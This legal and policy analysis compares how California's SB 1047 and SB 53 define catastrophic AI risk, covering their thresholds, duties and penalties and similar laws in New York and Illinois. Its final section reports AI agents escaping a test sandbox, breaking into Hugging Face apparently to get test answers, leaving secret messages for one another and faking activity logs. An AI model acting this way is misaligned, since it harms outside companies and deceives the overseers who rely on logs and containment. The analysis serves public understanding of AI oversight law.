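# How California's SB 53 defines catastrophic AI risk, compared with SB 1047

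## The two bills and how the second followed the first

California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024 and signed SB 53 in September 2025. The central term in SB 1047 was "critical harm," which meant mass casualties, at least $500 million in damage of certain kinds, or other comparably grave harm. SB 53 instead uses "catastrophic risk," which means a foreseeable and material risk that an AI model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of a listed kind.

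State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, wrote both bills. SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care against critical harm. Reasonable care, the ordinary negligence standard, means the precautions a sensible person would take in the circumstances. SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires developers to publish how they deal with catastrophic risk and to report certain incidents to the state. "Frontier" in both titles refers to the most capable general-purpose models of the day.

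### Whom each bill covers

Both bills identify models by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, and both set the threshold at 10^26 operations. SB 1047 defined a "computing cluster" as linked machines with a capacity of at least 10^20 operations a second. A cluster with exactly that capacity, running at full speed, would take a million seconds, or about 11.6 days, to reach the threshold.

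SB 1047 defined a "covered model" as one whose training took more than 10^26 operations and also cost more than $100 million at average market prices for cloud computing, according to the text in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws (*Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, 2024). The two thresholds coincide when a dollar buys 10^18 operations. If computing became cheaper than that, the cost threshold would determine which models were covered. At half the price, for example, a developer could use 2 × 10^26 operations and still stay outside the bill. SB 1047 would also have applied to anyone who fine-tuned a covered model (trained it further on new data) using at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million. From 2027 a state agency would have reset the compute thresholds every year, but the dollar thresholds would have changed only with inflation.

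SB 53 sets no minimum training cost for a model to be covered. The enacted text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used for any later fine-tuning or other material changes by the developer. A model first trained with 8 × 10^25 operations becomes a frontier model once its developer uses another 3 × 10^25 operations to improve it. Anyone who trains or begins to train such a model is a frontier developer and has some basic duties.

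The heavier duties apply only to large frontier developers, meaning those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A small laboratory controlled by a big corporation therefore counts as large, but a well-funded independent start-up with little revenue does not, even if its model is highly capable.

The same sums of money turn up in both bills with different jobs, and the $500 million figure is the easiest to misread.

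| Sum | In SB 1047 | In SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | Training cost above which a model was covered | None in the final law |
| $500 million | Damage large enough to count as critical harm | Annual revenue above which a developer has the heavier duties |
| $1 billion | None | Property damage above which an incident counts as catastrophic |

The $500 million figure in SB 1047 helped define the harms that developers had to guard against. That duty applied before any loss occurred, and the state could sue before losses reached $500 million.

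### The veto

Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, and legislators softened it in August after talks with the industry. The main changes, according to the news site Tech Policy Press, replaced criminal penalties for perjury with civil ones, removed a proposed regulator called the Frontier Model Division (a nine-member Board of Frontier Models remained in the final text), and lowered the developer's duty from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care". The Assembly passed the bill 48 to 16 on August 28, and the Senate passed it 30 to 9 the next day. Newsom vetoed it on September 29.

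In his message vetoing SB 1047, Newsom (2024) wrote that regulating only the largest and most expensive models "could give the public a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous or more so. He also objected that the bill would apply strict standards to a large model even when it did something trivial, without considering whether a system was used in a high-risk setting or handled sensitive data.

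His other reason concerned evidence. Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and accepted that a California-only approach might be warranted if Congress did nothing. But he wanted any such law to rest on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems, meaning a study of what the models can do and how fast that is changing.

Newsom's veto message does not mention the $500 million figure or discuss the definition of critical harm, the duty of reasonable care or the Attorney General's power to sue. He may have had private views on all of these, and companies had lobbied about liability. On the public record, though, the later increase from $500 million to $1 billion was not a response to anything in the veto.

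### The Working Group

In the same month, Newsom asked three academics and policy experts for the analysis he had found missing. They were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice who then led the Carnegie Endowment. Their Working Group published a draft in March 2025, received more than 60 responses, and issued its final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), on June 17. The report takes no position on any particular bill. It sets out principles, several of which bear directly on SB 53's final form.

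The best known is "trust but verify". Developers know more about their models than anyone else, so policy should make them disclose what they know and let outsiders check it. The Working Group's cautionary example was the cigarette companies, which had internal research on the harm of smoking and spent years casting public doubt on it. Bommasani and colleagues concluded that disclosure without independent checking is not enough. Their chapter on transparency adds that disclosure does not by itself make anyone accountable or compensate anyone for harm.

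The Working Group advised considering marginal risk when choosing which dangers to regulate. Marginal risk is the risk a model adds beyond what society already faces from older technology such as search engines. For example, a chatbot that repeats a poison recipe available in a library adds little risk, but one that can correct a would-be poisoner's mistakes at each step may add a great deal.

The group also sorted risks by how good the evidence for them was. Scams, bias and privacy violations were already well documented. The evidence was partial but growing for AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of human control over a model, and some of it had appeared since the veto. For example, Anthropic had added safeguards to its Claude Opus 4 model in May 2025 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. The Legislature later named the same three dangers in its findings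 for SB 53. The law therefore targets the category of risk on which experts disagreed most, which partly explains why it was designed to gather information.

As part of that method, the Working Group recommended requiring developers to report harmful events and letting users report them voluntarily. It wanted the list of reportable events to start narrow, because reporting systems in other fields had collected so many reports that important cases were hard to find. Agencies could widen the list as they learned more.

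Its advice on thresholds was less comfortable for the drafters. Bommasani and colleagues wrote that generic tests based on the developer "seem to be generally undesirable", and they pointed to DeepSeek, a relatively small Chinese company with a highly capable model. Tests of company size could miss such firms and cover big companies from other industries that were only experimenting with AI. They also advised against using training compute alone. A developer can estimate compute before training starts, and outsiders can sometimes verify it, but it is a weak guide to danger. They thought it might serve best as an easy first filter to find the companies that deserve a closer look.

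### From a small bill to a signed law

Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025 as a much smaller bill. It was built from two parts of SB 1047 that remained politically viable after the veto: protection for whistleblowers at AI companies and a plan for a public computing cluster called CalCompute. The Senate passed that version 37 to 0.

In July, three weeks after the Working Group reported, Senator Scott Wiener's office announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* that SB 53 would now require the largest AI companies to publish their safety protocols and report critical safety incidents. The US Senate had just voted 99 to 1 to remove a provision that would have stopped states from regulating AI.

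SB 53's scope narrowed over the summer. The July draft covered every developer using more than 10^26 operations to train a model, regardless of revenue. At a hearing on July 16, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) added a revenue threshold of $100 million, to spare smaller start-ups, and a requirement for annual outside audits from 2030. Amendments on September 5 raised the threshold to $500 million and removed the audits. They also removed the Attorney General's power to redefine by regulation which developers the law covers. Instead, the state's Department of Technology must send the Legislature recommended updates each year, beginning by January 1, 2027. The same amendments finalized the definition of catastrophic risk.

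Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. In *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message*, Newsom (2025) called the Working Group's report a "roadmap" and presented the law as building on it. He also asked the Legislature to align the law with any federal standards that match or exceed its protections, so that companies do not face duplicate rules. The law was to take effect on January 1, 2026 (Morrison Foerster, 2025).

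SB 53 follows the roadmap fairly closely on marginal risk and incident reporting. In a second analysis, dated September 11, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) tied the kinds of incident in the definition to the Working Group's test, arguing that each involves something that used to require an expert. Information that anyone could get in much the same form elsewhere does not count. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and members of the public may report them too.

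The law requires less verification than the Working Group advised. Developers must describe how they use outside assessors, but nobody has to certify that they follow their own plans. The committee acknowledged this gap, noting that the deleted audit requirement had matched the Working Group's emphasis on independent evaluation. In the California Governor's Office announcement, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), the Working Group's three leaders said only that the law "moves us towards" their principles.

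SB 53's thresholds are odd given why Newsom vetoed SB 1047. He had argued that size is a poor guide to danger, and his experts had warned against relying on compute alone or on the developer's size. Yet the law he signed uses the same compute threshold as SB 1047 and adds a revenue test. The Legislature partly conceded this in its findings, acknowledging that smaller companies' models may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and that new legislation may then be needed. Business groups, which had their own reasons to object, pressed the criticism harder.

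A crude threshold is easier to defend in a disclosure law than in a law about conduct, because a company covered by mistake has to publish some documents rather than justify its engineering in court. This argument doesn't excuse missing companies that the law should cover.

Gathering evidence has remained a purpose of SB 53 since it was drafted. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer and Cuéllar as a co-author, describes SB 53 as a way out of the dilemma between making rules too early, which may lock in mistakes, and making them too late, which may leave people exposed. New York and Illinois had adopted similar frameworks by the time the report appeared in November 2026. *Trust but Verify* also states that California still needed to strengthen its system for evaluating models and ensure that the government receives enough information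 about serious incidents.

### Answering for harm, and disclosing

A law can hold a company responsible for harm by setting a standard of conduct and letting a court decide whether the company met it. A disclosure law instead requires the company to say truthfully what it is doing, and the company breaks the law by staying silent or misleading people.

Suppose a developer tests whether its model can help people make biological weapons, using a method that most of its competitors consider weak. It describes the method honestly in its published plan and follows the plan fully. Someone then uses the model to make a pathogen that kills 60 people. Under SB 1047, the Attorney General could have argued that a careful developer would have tested better, and a court could have compared the developer's plan with those of its competitors before deciding on damages. Under SB 53, the developer must report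 the incident, but using a weak test is not itself a violation, because the developer followed its published plan.

The two bills overlap. Like SB 53, SB 1047 would have required developers to publish their safety protocols and report incidents. SB 53 also goes beyond disclosure, since it requires a large frontier developer to comply with the plan it publishes. The developer chooses what to promise, but the plan must address a list of topics set by the law.

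While SB 53 awaited Newsom's decision, Senator Scott Wiener's office said in a press release, *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, that the bill "does not impose any new liability for harms caused by AI systems." Victims can still try an ordinary negligence claim, but the law gives them no new ground for one. SB 1047 had included an enforceable duty of care, but SB 53 mentions due care only in its opening findings, where the Legislature observed that collective safety will depend in part on developers "taking due care" in proportion to the foreseeable risks.

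## The two definitions compared, element by element

SB 1047's duty of reasonable care and SB 53's duties of disclosure both depend on a definition of the worst harm an AI model might cause. SB 1047 defined "critical harm" as a kind of event, while SB 53 defines "catastrophic risk" as the chance that an event will happen. Most of the practical differences between the definitions come from the different events they describe.

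The final text of SB 1047, in AGORA, gives critical harm four limbs, meaning alternative ways to meet the definition. In each, a covered model or a copy of one must have "caused or materially enabled" the harm:

- Someone creates or uses a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon and causes mass casualties.
- Cyberattacks on critical infrastructure cause mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, and the model either carried out the attacks or gave precise instructions for them.
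- A model acting with limited human oversight causes harm on the same scale by doing something that would be a crime if a human did it.
- Some other grave harm to public safety and security occurs, of comparable severity.

SB 53's definition, in AGORA's copy of the enacted law, has two parts. The first is scale: more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The second is conduct. In that incident, the model must do one of these things:

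- give expert-level help in creating or releasing one of the same four types of weapon;
- act without meaningful human oversight, either in a cyberattack or in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

| Element | Critical harm (SB 1047) | Catastrophic risk (SB 53) | SB 53's reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the term names | A harm | A "foreseeable and material risk" of harm | Different in kind |
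| People | "Mass casualties", with no number | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | Clearer, perhaps wider |
| Money | At least $500 million in damage, rising with inflation | More than $1 billion in property damage or loss, fixed | Narrower |
| Link to the harm | Model caused or materially enabled it | Developer's work with the model will materially contribute to it | Probably wider |
| Number of events | A series of cyberattacks counts; no single-incident limit | One incident | Narrower |
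| Weapons | Only mass casualties count | Property damage counts too | Wider |
| Cyberattacks | Critical infrastructure only; human-led attacks can count | Any target; only attacks without meaningful human oversight | Mixed |
| Other crimes | Any Penal Code crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence | Murder, assault, extortion, theft | Narrower |
| Loss of control | Not a separate limb | Listed, with no crime needed | Wider |
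| Comparable grave harms | Included | Not included | Narrower |
| Lawful federal activity | No exclusion | Excluded | Narrower |
| Lost share value | Not mentioned | Excluded | Narrower |

### Reading the elements

SB 1047 addressed probability in its duties rather than in its definition. Those duties concerned an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, and courts usually judge whether a risk is unreasonable by weighing the danger against the burden of avoiding it. SB 53's phrase "foreseeable and material" includes no such balancing. A very useful model with a small but real chance of helping someone kill 60 people might have posed a reasonable risk under SB 1047, yet still pose a catastrophic risk under SB 53. No court has settled how small a chance can be before it stops being "material."

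SB 1047's term "mass casualties" would also have caused disputes. Casualties normally include the wounded, so the bill may well have counted injuries, but a court would have had to decide how many casualties were enough. SB 53 sets the threshold at more than 50 people, and the natural reading adds the dead and the seriously injured together. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's September 2025 bill analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), leaves out the injuries in its opening, which describes catastrophic risks as those causing "more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage", although it gives the full definition two pages later.

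SB 1047 would have adjusted its $500 million damage threshold for inflation. At 3% a year, it would have reached SB 53's $1 billion in about 23 years. SB 53's threshold stays fixed until the Legislature changes it, and the Department of Technology's annual recommendations need not cover the definition of catastrophic risk.

The bills also differ in what counts towards each sum. SB 1047 referred simply to "damage". SB 53 counts only damage to or loss of property, including intangible property, and excludes any fall in the value of equity. If an autonomous cyberattack destroys $300 million of a company's data and equipment and its shares then lose $5 billion in value, only the $300 million counts under SB 53.

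SB 53's causal test looks somewhat easier to meet. SB 1047's word "enable" suggests making possible something that otherwise wasn't, whereas under SB 53 several causes can each contribute materially to the same event. The difference may be slight, because neither text defines its phrase and both exclude harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to it.

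Both texts also exclude harm from information that is already public, but they define public differently. SB 1047 excluded information that an ordinary person could reasonably get from sources other than a covered model or its derivatives. Those sources could include a chatbot too small to be covered. SB 53 requires a source other than a foundation model, a category that includes general-purpose models of any size, so a developer cannot claim that information is public because a rival's chatbot provides it. But SB 53 drops the reference to an ordinary person, so a synthesis method in an obscure technical archive may count as public even if few people could have found it.

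SB 53's whistleblower protections contain a second definition of catastrophic risk. It has the same thresholds and list of conduct but covers any foundation model. A safety employee at a frontier developer can therefore report a catastrophic risk from a company model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations.

### Scale and conduct together

An event must meet both parts of SB 53's definition. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* wrongly implies that one is enough, because it lists the casualty and damage threshold and the three kinds of conduct as four bullet points joined by "or". It also gives the threshold as "50 or more people" and "at least $1 billion", but the law requires more than 50 people or more than $1 billion. The law firm Goodwin (2025) gets the threshold right but introduces the conduct with "includes scenarios such as", which wrongly suggests that other kinds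 of conduct also count.

If a hospital's AI system recommended the wrong dose of a drug after a faulty update and seriously injured 200 patients, Goodwin's wording could count this as a catastrophe. SB 53 would not, because the model did not help with a weapon, commit a listed crime or evade anyone's control. SB 1047 might have covered it, either as conduct amounting to a crime of gross negligence or under the provision for comparable harms.

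If a model evades its user's control and deletes a small firm's files, the damage is far too small to meet the statute's definition. The incident would be enough if the Future of Privacy Forum's bullets were alternatives. But because SB 53 defines a risk, the incident could still be evidence that the same model might do something much worse, and the developer would have to consider whether that larger event was foreseeable.

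### Five cases

The cases below assume that both laws cover the model, that any infrastructure is in California, and that no public source offered the same help as the model. For SB 53, the question is whether a foreseeable and material risk of the event would count as a catastrophic risk.

| Event | Critical harm? | Catastrophic risk? |
|---|---|---|
| A model acting alone attacks a power grid and does $700 million in damage | Yes | No |
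| A human hacker follows a model's precise instructions and does $2 billion in damage to critical infrastructure | Yes | Probably not |
| A terrorist with a model's expert help releases radioactive material, causing $3 billion in property damage and no casualties | Not under the weapons limb; perhaps under another | Yes |
| A chemical weapon made with a model's expert help seriously injures 60 people and kills nobody | Probably | Yes |
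| A model acting alone commits 60 thefts of $20 million each | Yes | Probably not |

The power grid attack falls $300 million short of SB 53's threshold. It would still qualify if the blackout killed or seriously injured more than 50 people, such as patients who depend on electrical equipment at home. Wrecked transformers count toward the dollar threshold as damaged property, but it is much less clear that a factory's lost week of production does. A blackout could therefore cost the state's economy several billion dollars and still fall short, if most of that was lost business. SB 1047 used the word "damage" without limiting it to property, which left more room to count lost business.

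The hacker's case shows the biggest gap in SB 53. Its cyberattack provision applies only when the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", and a criminal who chooses the target and carries out each step is supervising closely. The state could stretch the statute's wording to argue that oversight is meaningful only when it comes from someone trying to prevent harm, or that a user who tricks a model into ignoring its safeguards has made it evade its developer's control.

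In a harder version, the hacker names a target, starts an AI agent and goes to bed. The agent finds the flaws, breaks in and does the damage by morning. The hacker gave an instruction but did not supervise, so SB 53 probably applies. Many cases fall between this one and a hacker who types every command, and courts have not said how much human involvement takes an attack outside the definition. SB 1047 largely avoided the problem for attacks on critical infrastructure, because it also covered a model that only gave precise instructions for the attack.

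SB 53's definition is plainly wider in the radiological case. SB 1047's weapons limb required mass casualties, so contaminating a city centre without hurting anyone did not meet it, however much the cleanup cost. The Attorney General would have had to rely on the limb for comparable harms or on the third limb, which extended to aiding and abetting a crime. Using the third limb would also have required arguing that a chatbot answering a terrorist's questions acts with limited human oversight.

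The 60 injuries from the chemical weapon exceed SB 53's minimum by nine. Under SB 1047, a court would have had to accept that 60 injuries and no deaths counted as mass casualties. It probably would have, particularly for a chemical weapon, but the text didn't guarantee it.

Suppose an AI model, acting autonomously, commits 60 thefts of $20 million each, for a total of $1.2 billion. SB 1047 didn't require losses from autonomous crime to come from a single incident, so the first 25 thefts would have met its $500 million threshold. SB 53 requires more than $1 billion from a single incident and doesn't define "incident". Draining 60 accounts at one bank in a night looks like one incident, but 60 thefts from unrelated companies over a year do not. If the thefts took place in one weekend and used the same software flaw, a court might count them as one incident or as several. SB 53 directs courts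 to interpret it liberally to achieve its purposes, which favours adding the losses together, but its drafting history favours counting them separately.

SB 53's short list of crimes has many other omissions, including arson and manslaughter, so if a model recklessly caused 60 deaths, they might not count as "murder". The word "cyberattack", which neither text defines, may cover some of these gaps, since an AI model that does serious damage will often do it by breaking into a computer system. The clause on evading control may cover others.

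### How the wording changed

In March 2024, SB 1047's central definition was still "hazardous capability" rather than critical harm, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024). The term meant a model's capacity to enable certain harms that would be "significantly more difficult" to cause without the model. The $500 million figure already applied to cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and to autonomous conduct that would be criminal in a human. Mass casualties appeared only in the part on weapons. A capability counted even if it would emerge only after outside experts had modified the model.

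By June the definition had shifted from what a model could do to the harm itself. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) shows that mass casualties had been added to the cyberattack and autonomous-crime categories, and that damage from cyberattacks could be counted across "multiple related incidents". At that stage the autonomous-crime category required a serious or violent felony. While softening other parts of the bill, legislators widened this category in the final text to any Penal Code crime involving intent, recklessness or gross negligence. They also replaced "autonomously" with the looser "limited human oversight".

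SB 53 went through a similar process in a single summer, mostly in the other direction. The July 2025 draft appears in that month's analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). That draft set the threshold at more than 100 people or more than $1 billion in damage to "rights in money or property", from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct". It also required a "dangerous capability", such as the ability to "conduct or assist in a cyberattack". The list of crimes covered extortion, theft and any serious or violent felony.

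Three of the five cases would have different results under the July draft. The hacker's attack would have counted, because the model assisted in it. The 60 thefts would probably have counted as a scheme or course of conduct. The chemical weapon would not have counted, because it injured fewer than 100 people. The Legislature removed "scheme, or course of conduct" from the draft, which is the best argument against reading "single incident" broadly today, since courts often treat such deletions as deliberate.

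The September text narrowed the conduct covered but broadened the bill by lowering the threshold from 100 people to 50. In its September analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed how amendments had narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns. The list includes the new exclusions and the merger of "dangerous capabilities" into the definition of catastrophic risk, but not the lower threshold. That change may have been made in exchange for the narrower conduct, though that is a guess.

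There appears to be no stated reason for either number. The findings that open SB 53 do not explain them, and the committee's two summaries of the bill simply report them. SB 53's drafters probably borrowed the $1 billion figure from New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, though that would not explain why anyone chose it. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, a month before Wiener expanded SB 53 (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). The blog post *RTFB the RAISE Act* quotes that bill's definition of critical harm: death or serious injury to 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion in damages to "rights in money or property". The July draft of SB 53 used the same unusual phrase and nearly the same numbers.

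### New York and Illinois

New York later adopted SB 53's version. Governor Kathy Hochul approved the RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it, and the amendment became law in March 2026. The privacy association IAPP's *The new frontier* calls the result a rapid example of the "Sacramento Effect", in which other states follow California's rules. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, uses SB 53's thresholds of more than 50 people and more than $1 billion, its single-incident limit, its three kinds of conduct, and its exclusions, including the one for lost equity.

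Before its final passage, Illinois bill SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, defined catastrophic risk with the same numbers and list of conduct as California's SB 53. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) confirms that the enacted law closely follows the California and New York definitions and thresholds. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) treats the three states' laws as a group built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

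The open questions about SB 53's wording now exist in three states. A ruling in one state on what counts as a single incident, or as meaningful human oversight, could persuade courts in the other two but would not bind them. Each state also has its own definitions of murder, assault, extortion and theft, so the same list of crimes may not cover exactly the same conduct in all three.

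## What each definition triggers: duties, reports and penalties

SB 1047's definition of critical harm would have determined which dangers a developer had to guard against and when it could not release a model. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk mostly determines what a developer must write down, publish and report.

### SB 1047: a standard of care

SB 1047's final text in AGORA required a developer, before training a model, to secure it against theft and misuse, build the ability to shut it down, and adopt a written safety and security protocol. The protocol had to describe the developer's tests, the conditions for a shutdown, and protections that would meet the developer's main duty, which was to take reasonable care not to produce a model with an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling a critical harm. A "full shutdown" meant stopping the training and every copy the developer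 controlled, but not copies that other people had already downloaded.

Before releasing the model or using it for anything beyond training and reasonable evaluation, the developer also had to assess whether it could cause a critical harm, keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. If an unreasonable risk remained, the bill banned the release. The developer made this judgement without needing a regulator's advance approval, but the Attorney General could challenge it in court.

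From 2026, an independent auditor would have checked each developer's compliance every year, and the chief technology officer or someone more senior would have signed an annual statement to the Attorney General. A court deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care would have considered the quality of its protocol, how faithfully it followed the protocol, how both compared with those of similar developers, and how rigorously it had investigated the risks. The bill called these considerations "relevant but not conclusive", so a developer could have fully followed a decent protocol and still lost the case.

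The $500 million figure set the scope of this duty, not a minimum loss for a lawsuit. The Attorney General could ask for an injunction without showing any loss. To win a civil penalty, he had to show that the violation caused death, bodily harm, theft or harm to property, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, but the bill set no minimum for any of these.

Suppose a developer promises in its protocol to test whether its model can attack power grids and water systems, then skips the tests to meet a launch date. Someone uses the model to break into a small water utility and does $2 million in damage. Although this is far below SB 1047's $500 million threshold for critical harm, the Attorney General could still have sought a penalty under the bill, because the developer broke a duty meant to prevent much larger attacks and the breach caused some harm to property. A careful developer whose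 model posed no unreasonable risk of critical harm would not have violated the bill, even if someone had used its model to do the same damage.

### SB 53: publish, follow and report

A large frontier developer must write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework. The enacted text in AGORA lists ten matters the framework must address, including the thresholds the company uses to identify dangerous capabilities, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased models, and the risks of using its models internally. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted in September 2025 that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for these disclosures. A company can therefore accept a large remaining risk without breaking SB 53, provided it describes its approach honestly and follows it. It can also drop a commitment if it publishes the change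 and its reasons within 30 days.

When any frontier developer releases a new model, it must publish a transparency report covering basics such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and how much outside evaluators were involved.

A model used only inside the company needs no transparency report. But a large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. These summaries are confidential. An earlier draft would have made such assessments public, according to the committee's list of amendments.

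Frontier developers must report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it, and large developers may not mislead anyone about whether they follow their frameworks. Statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time are exempt.

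Whistleblower protection is the only part of SB 53 that individuals can enforce themselves. It covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the act, to the Attorney General, federal authorities or certain people within the company. If an employee shows that such a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

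SB 1047 would have protected all of a developer's employees, as well as contractors and unpaid advisers working on critical harm. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell 2025), published by the San Francisco Public Press, criticised late amendments to SB 53 for narrowing who qualifies for protection. Employees who don't qualify keep California's general whistleblower protection, but that mainly covers reports of broken laws. Because SB 53 sets no limit on risk, a serious danger can easily be lawful, and an engineer outside the safety team who warns of such a danger may have little protection.

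### Penalties

SB 1047 tied its penalties to the cost of the computing power used to train the model. The maximum was 10% of that cost for a first violation and 30% for each later one. For a $100 million training run, the maximum would have been $10 million for the first violation and $30 million for each later one. The Attorney General could also have sought damages, including punitive damages.

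SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation, regardless of how much the model cost. A company that only just counts as large, with $500 million in annual revenue, would pay at most 0.2% of that revenue for one violation. The cap was $10 million until the September 2025 amendments, according to the committee's analysis. That earlier cap would have matched SB 1047's maximum for a first violation on a $100 million training run.

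SB 53's penalties are easier to trigger, though. The state does not have to show harm or an imminent threat, so failing to publish a required document is enough. The total penalty could also grow, because the statute has no rule for counting violations. If a company ignores one promise in its framework while releasing five models, a court might find one violation or five.

SB 53's civil penalties apply only to large frontier developers. A smaller frontier developer must still report critical safety incidents and tell the truth about catastrophic risk, but it faces no civil penalty under the act for failing to do either. Only the Attorney General can sue for a penalty, and the act gives people harmed by a model no new right to sue.

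The first public accusation under SB 53 came in February 2026, within six weeks of the law taking effect, when a watchdog group, the Midas Project, alleged that OpenAI had broken its own safety commitments by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. The law requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53." Fortune wrote that the company might face millions of dollars in fines, which would require a court to find several violations. The Midas Project cannot bring that case, so its complaint can lead to a penalty only if the Attorney General takes it up.

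### The Hugging Face intrusion

The reporting rule had its first major test in July 2026. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability in a closed environment, with their usual safety filters switched off. The public broadcaster KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the models got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, apparently to find the test answers. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* describes an attack by hundreds of agents that lasted about two and a half days. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

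SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident.

| Kind of incident | Does the intrusion fit? |
|---|---|
| Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, or alters or takes them, without authority, and death or bodily injury results | No: no reported injury |
| A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm | No: the conduct fits, but no reported loss comes near $1 billion |
| A developer or user loses control of a frontier model, and death or bodily injury results | No: control was lost, but with no reported injury |
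| A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguable |

At a legislative hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said that the intrusion "did not meet the threshold" for a report. The office later told the San Francisco news site Mission Local that the law was never meant to force AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident. The intrusion plainly did not meet the threshold for the first three kinds of incident. The agents did attack a company without human oversight and evade their developer's control, and the definition of catastrophic risk includes both kinds of conduct, but the harm was far too small.

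The fourth kind of incident is harder to dismiss, because it requires no injury or damage. The law has an exclusion for evaluations, but it applies only to this kind of incident, and only to an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning deception aimed at the developer's controls or monitoring. That is narrower than KQED's report that the law expressly excludes the sort of evaluation OpenAI was running. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking, so the exclusion would cover an agent hacking its assigned target but not one falsifying its logs to mislead OpenAI.

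There is evidence that the agents did something like this. Mission Local, citing an independent investigation by the research nonprofit METR, reports that they left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their activity logs. The remaining question is whether the deception demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI could argue that the agents were trying to get test answers and that it had removed safeguards that remain in its public models. But agents that can escape, coordinate and conceal what they did would be much more dangerous if they next targeted a hospital network. The second argument seems stronger, though a court could reasonably disagree. METR's findings came out in late August, after Snow had given the state's view, and they make that view harder to defend.

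The rules also leave a gap before anyone is hurt. If an agent escapes and starts interfering with hospital equipment, without deceiving its developer, this isn't a critical safety incident of the third kind until someone is injured. The 24-hour rule doesn't apply before then either, because it covers only critical safety incidents.

OpenAI might have had to report the intrusion under the July 2025 draft. It would have had to if the draft treated loss of control as reportable even without an injury. According to the committee's September analysis, later amendments narrowed "certain categories" of incident to those that actually result in harm. The final law requires an injury in the categories for unauthorized access to model weights and for loss of control.

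SB 1047 would probably have required a report too, assuming the models were big enough to be covered. Its term was "artificial intelligence safety incident", meaning an event that demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm in one of four ways:

- a model autonomously does something its user did not request;
- model weights escape, or someone steals, misuses, releases or gains access to them without authority;
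- technical or administrative controls critically fail;
- someone makes unauthorized use of a model to cause or materially enable critical harm.

The intrusion fits the first and third of these, since OpenAI had told its models to hack but not to leave the test environment, and its containment failed. This part of the bill had no exception for evaluations. The state would still have had to show that the escape raised the risk of a critical harm, but the harm did not have to occur. Wiener told Mission Local he believed SB 1047 would have covered the incident. As the bill's author and a candidate for Congress at the time, he had an interest in that view, but the text supports it.

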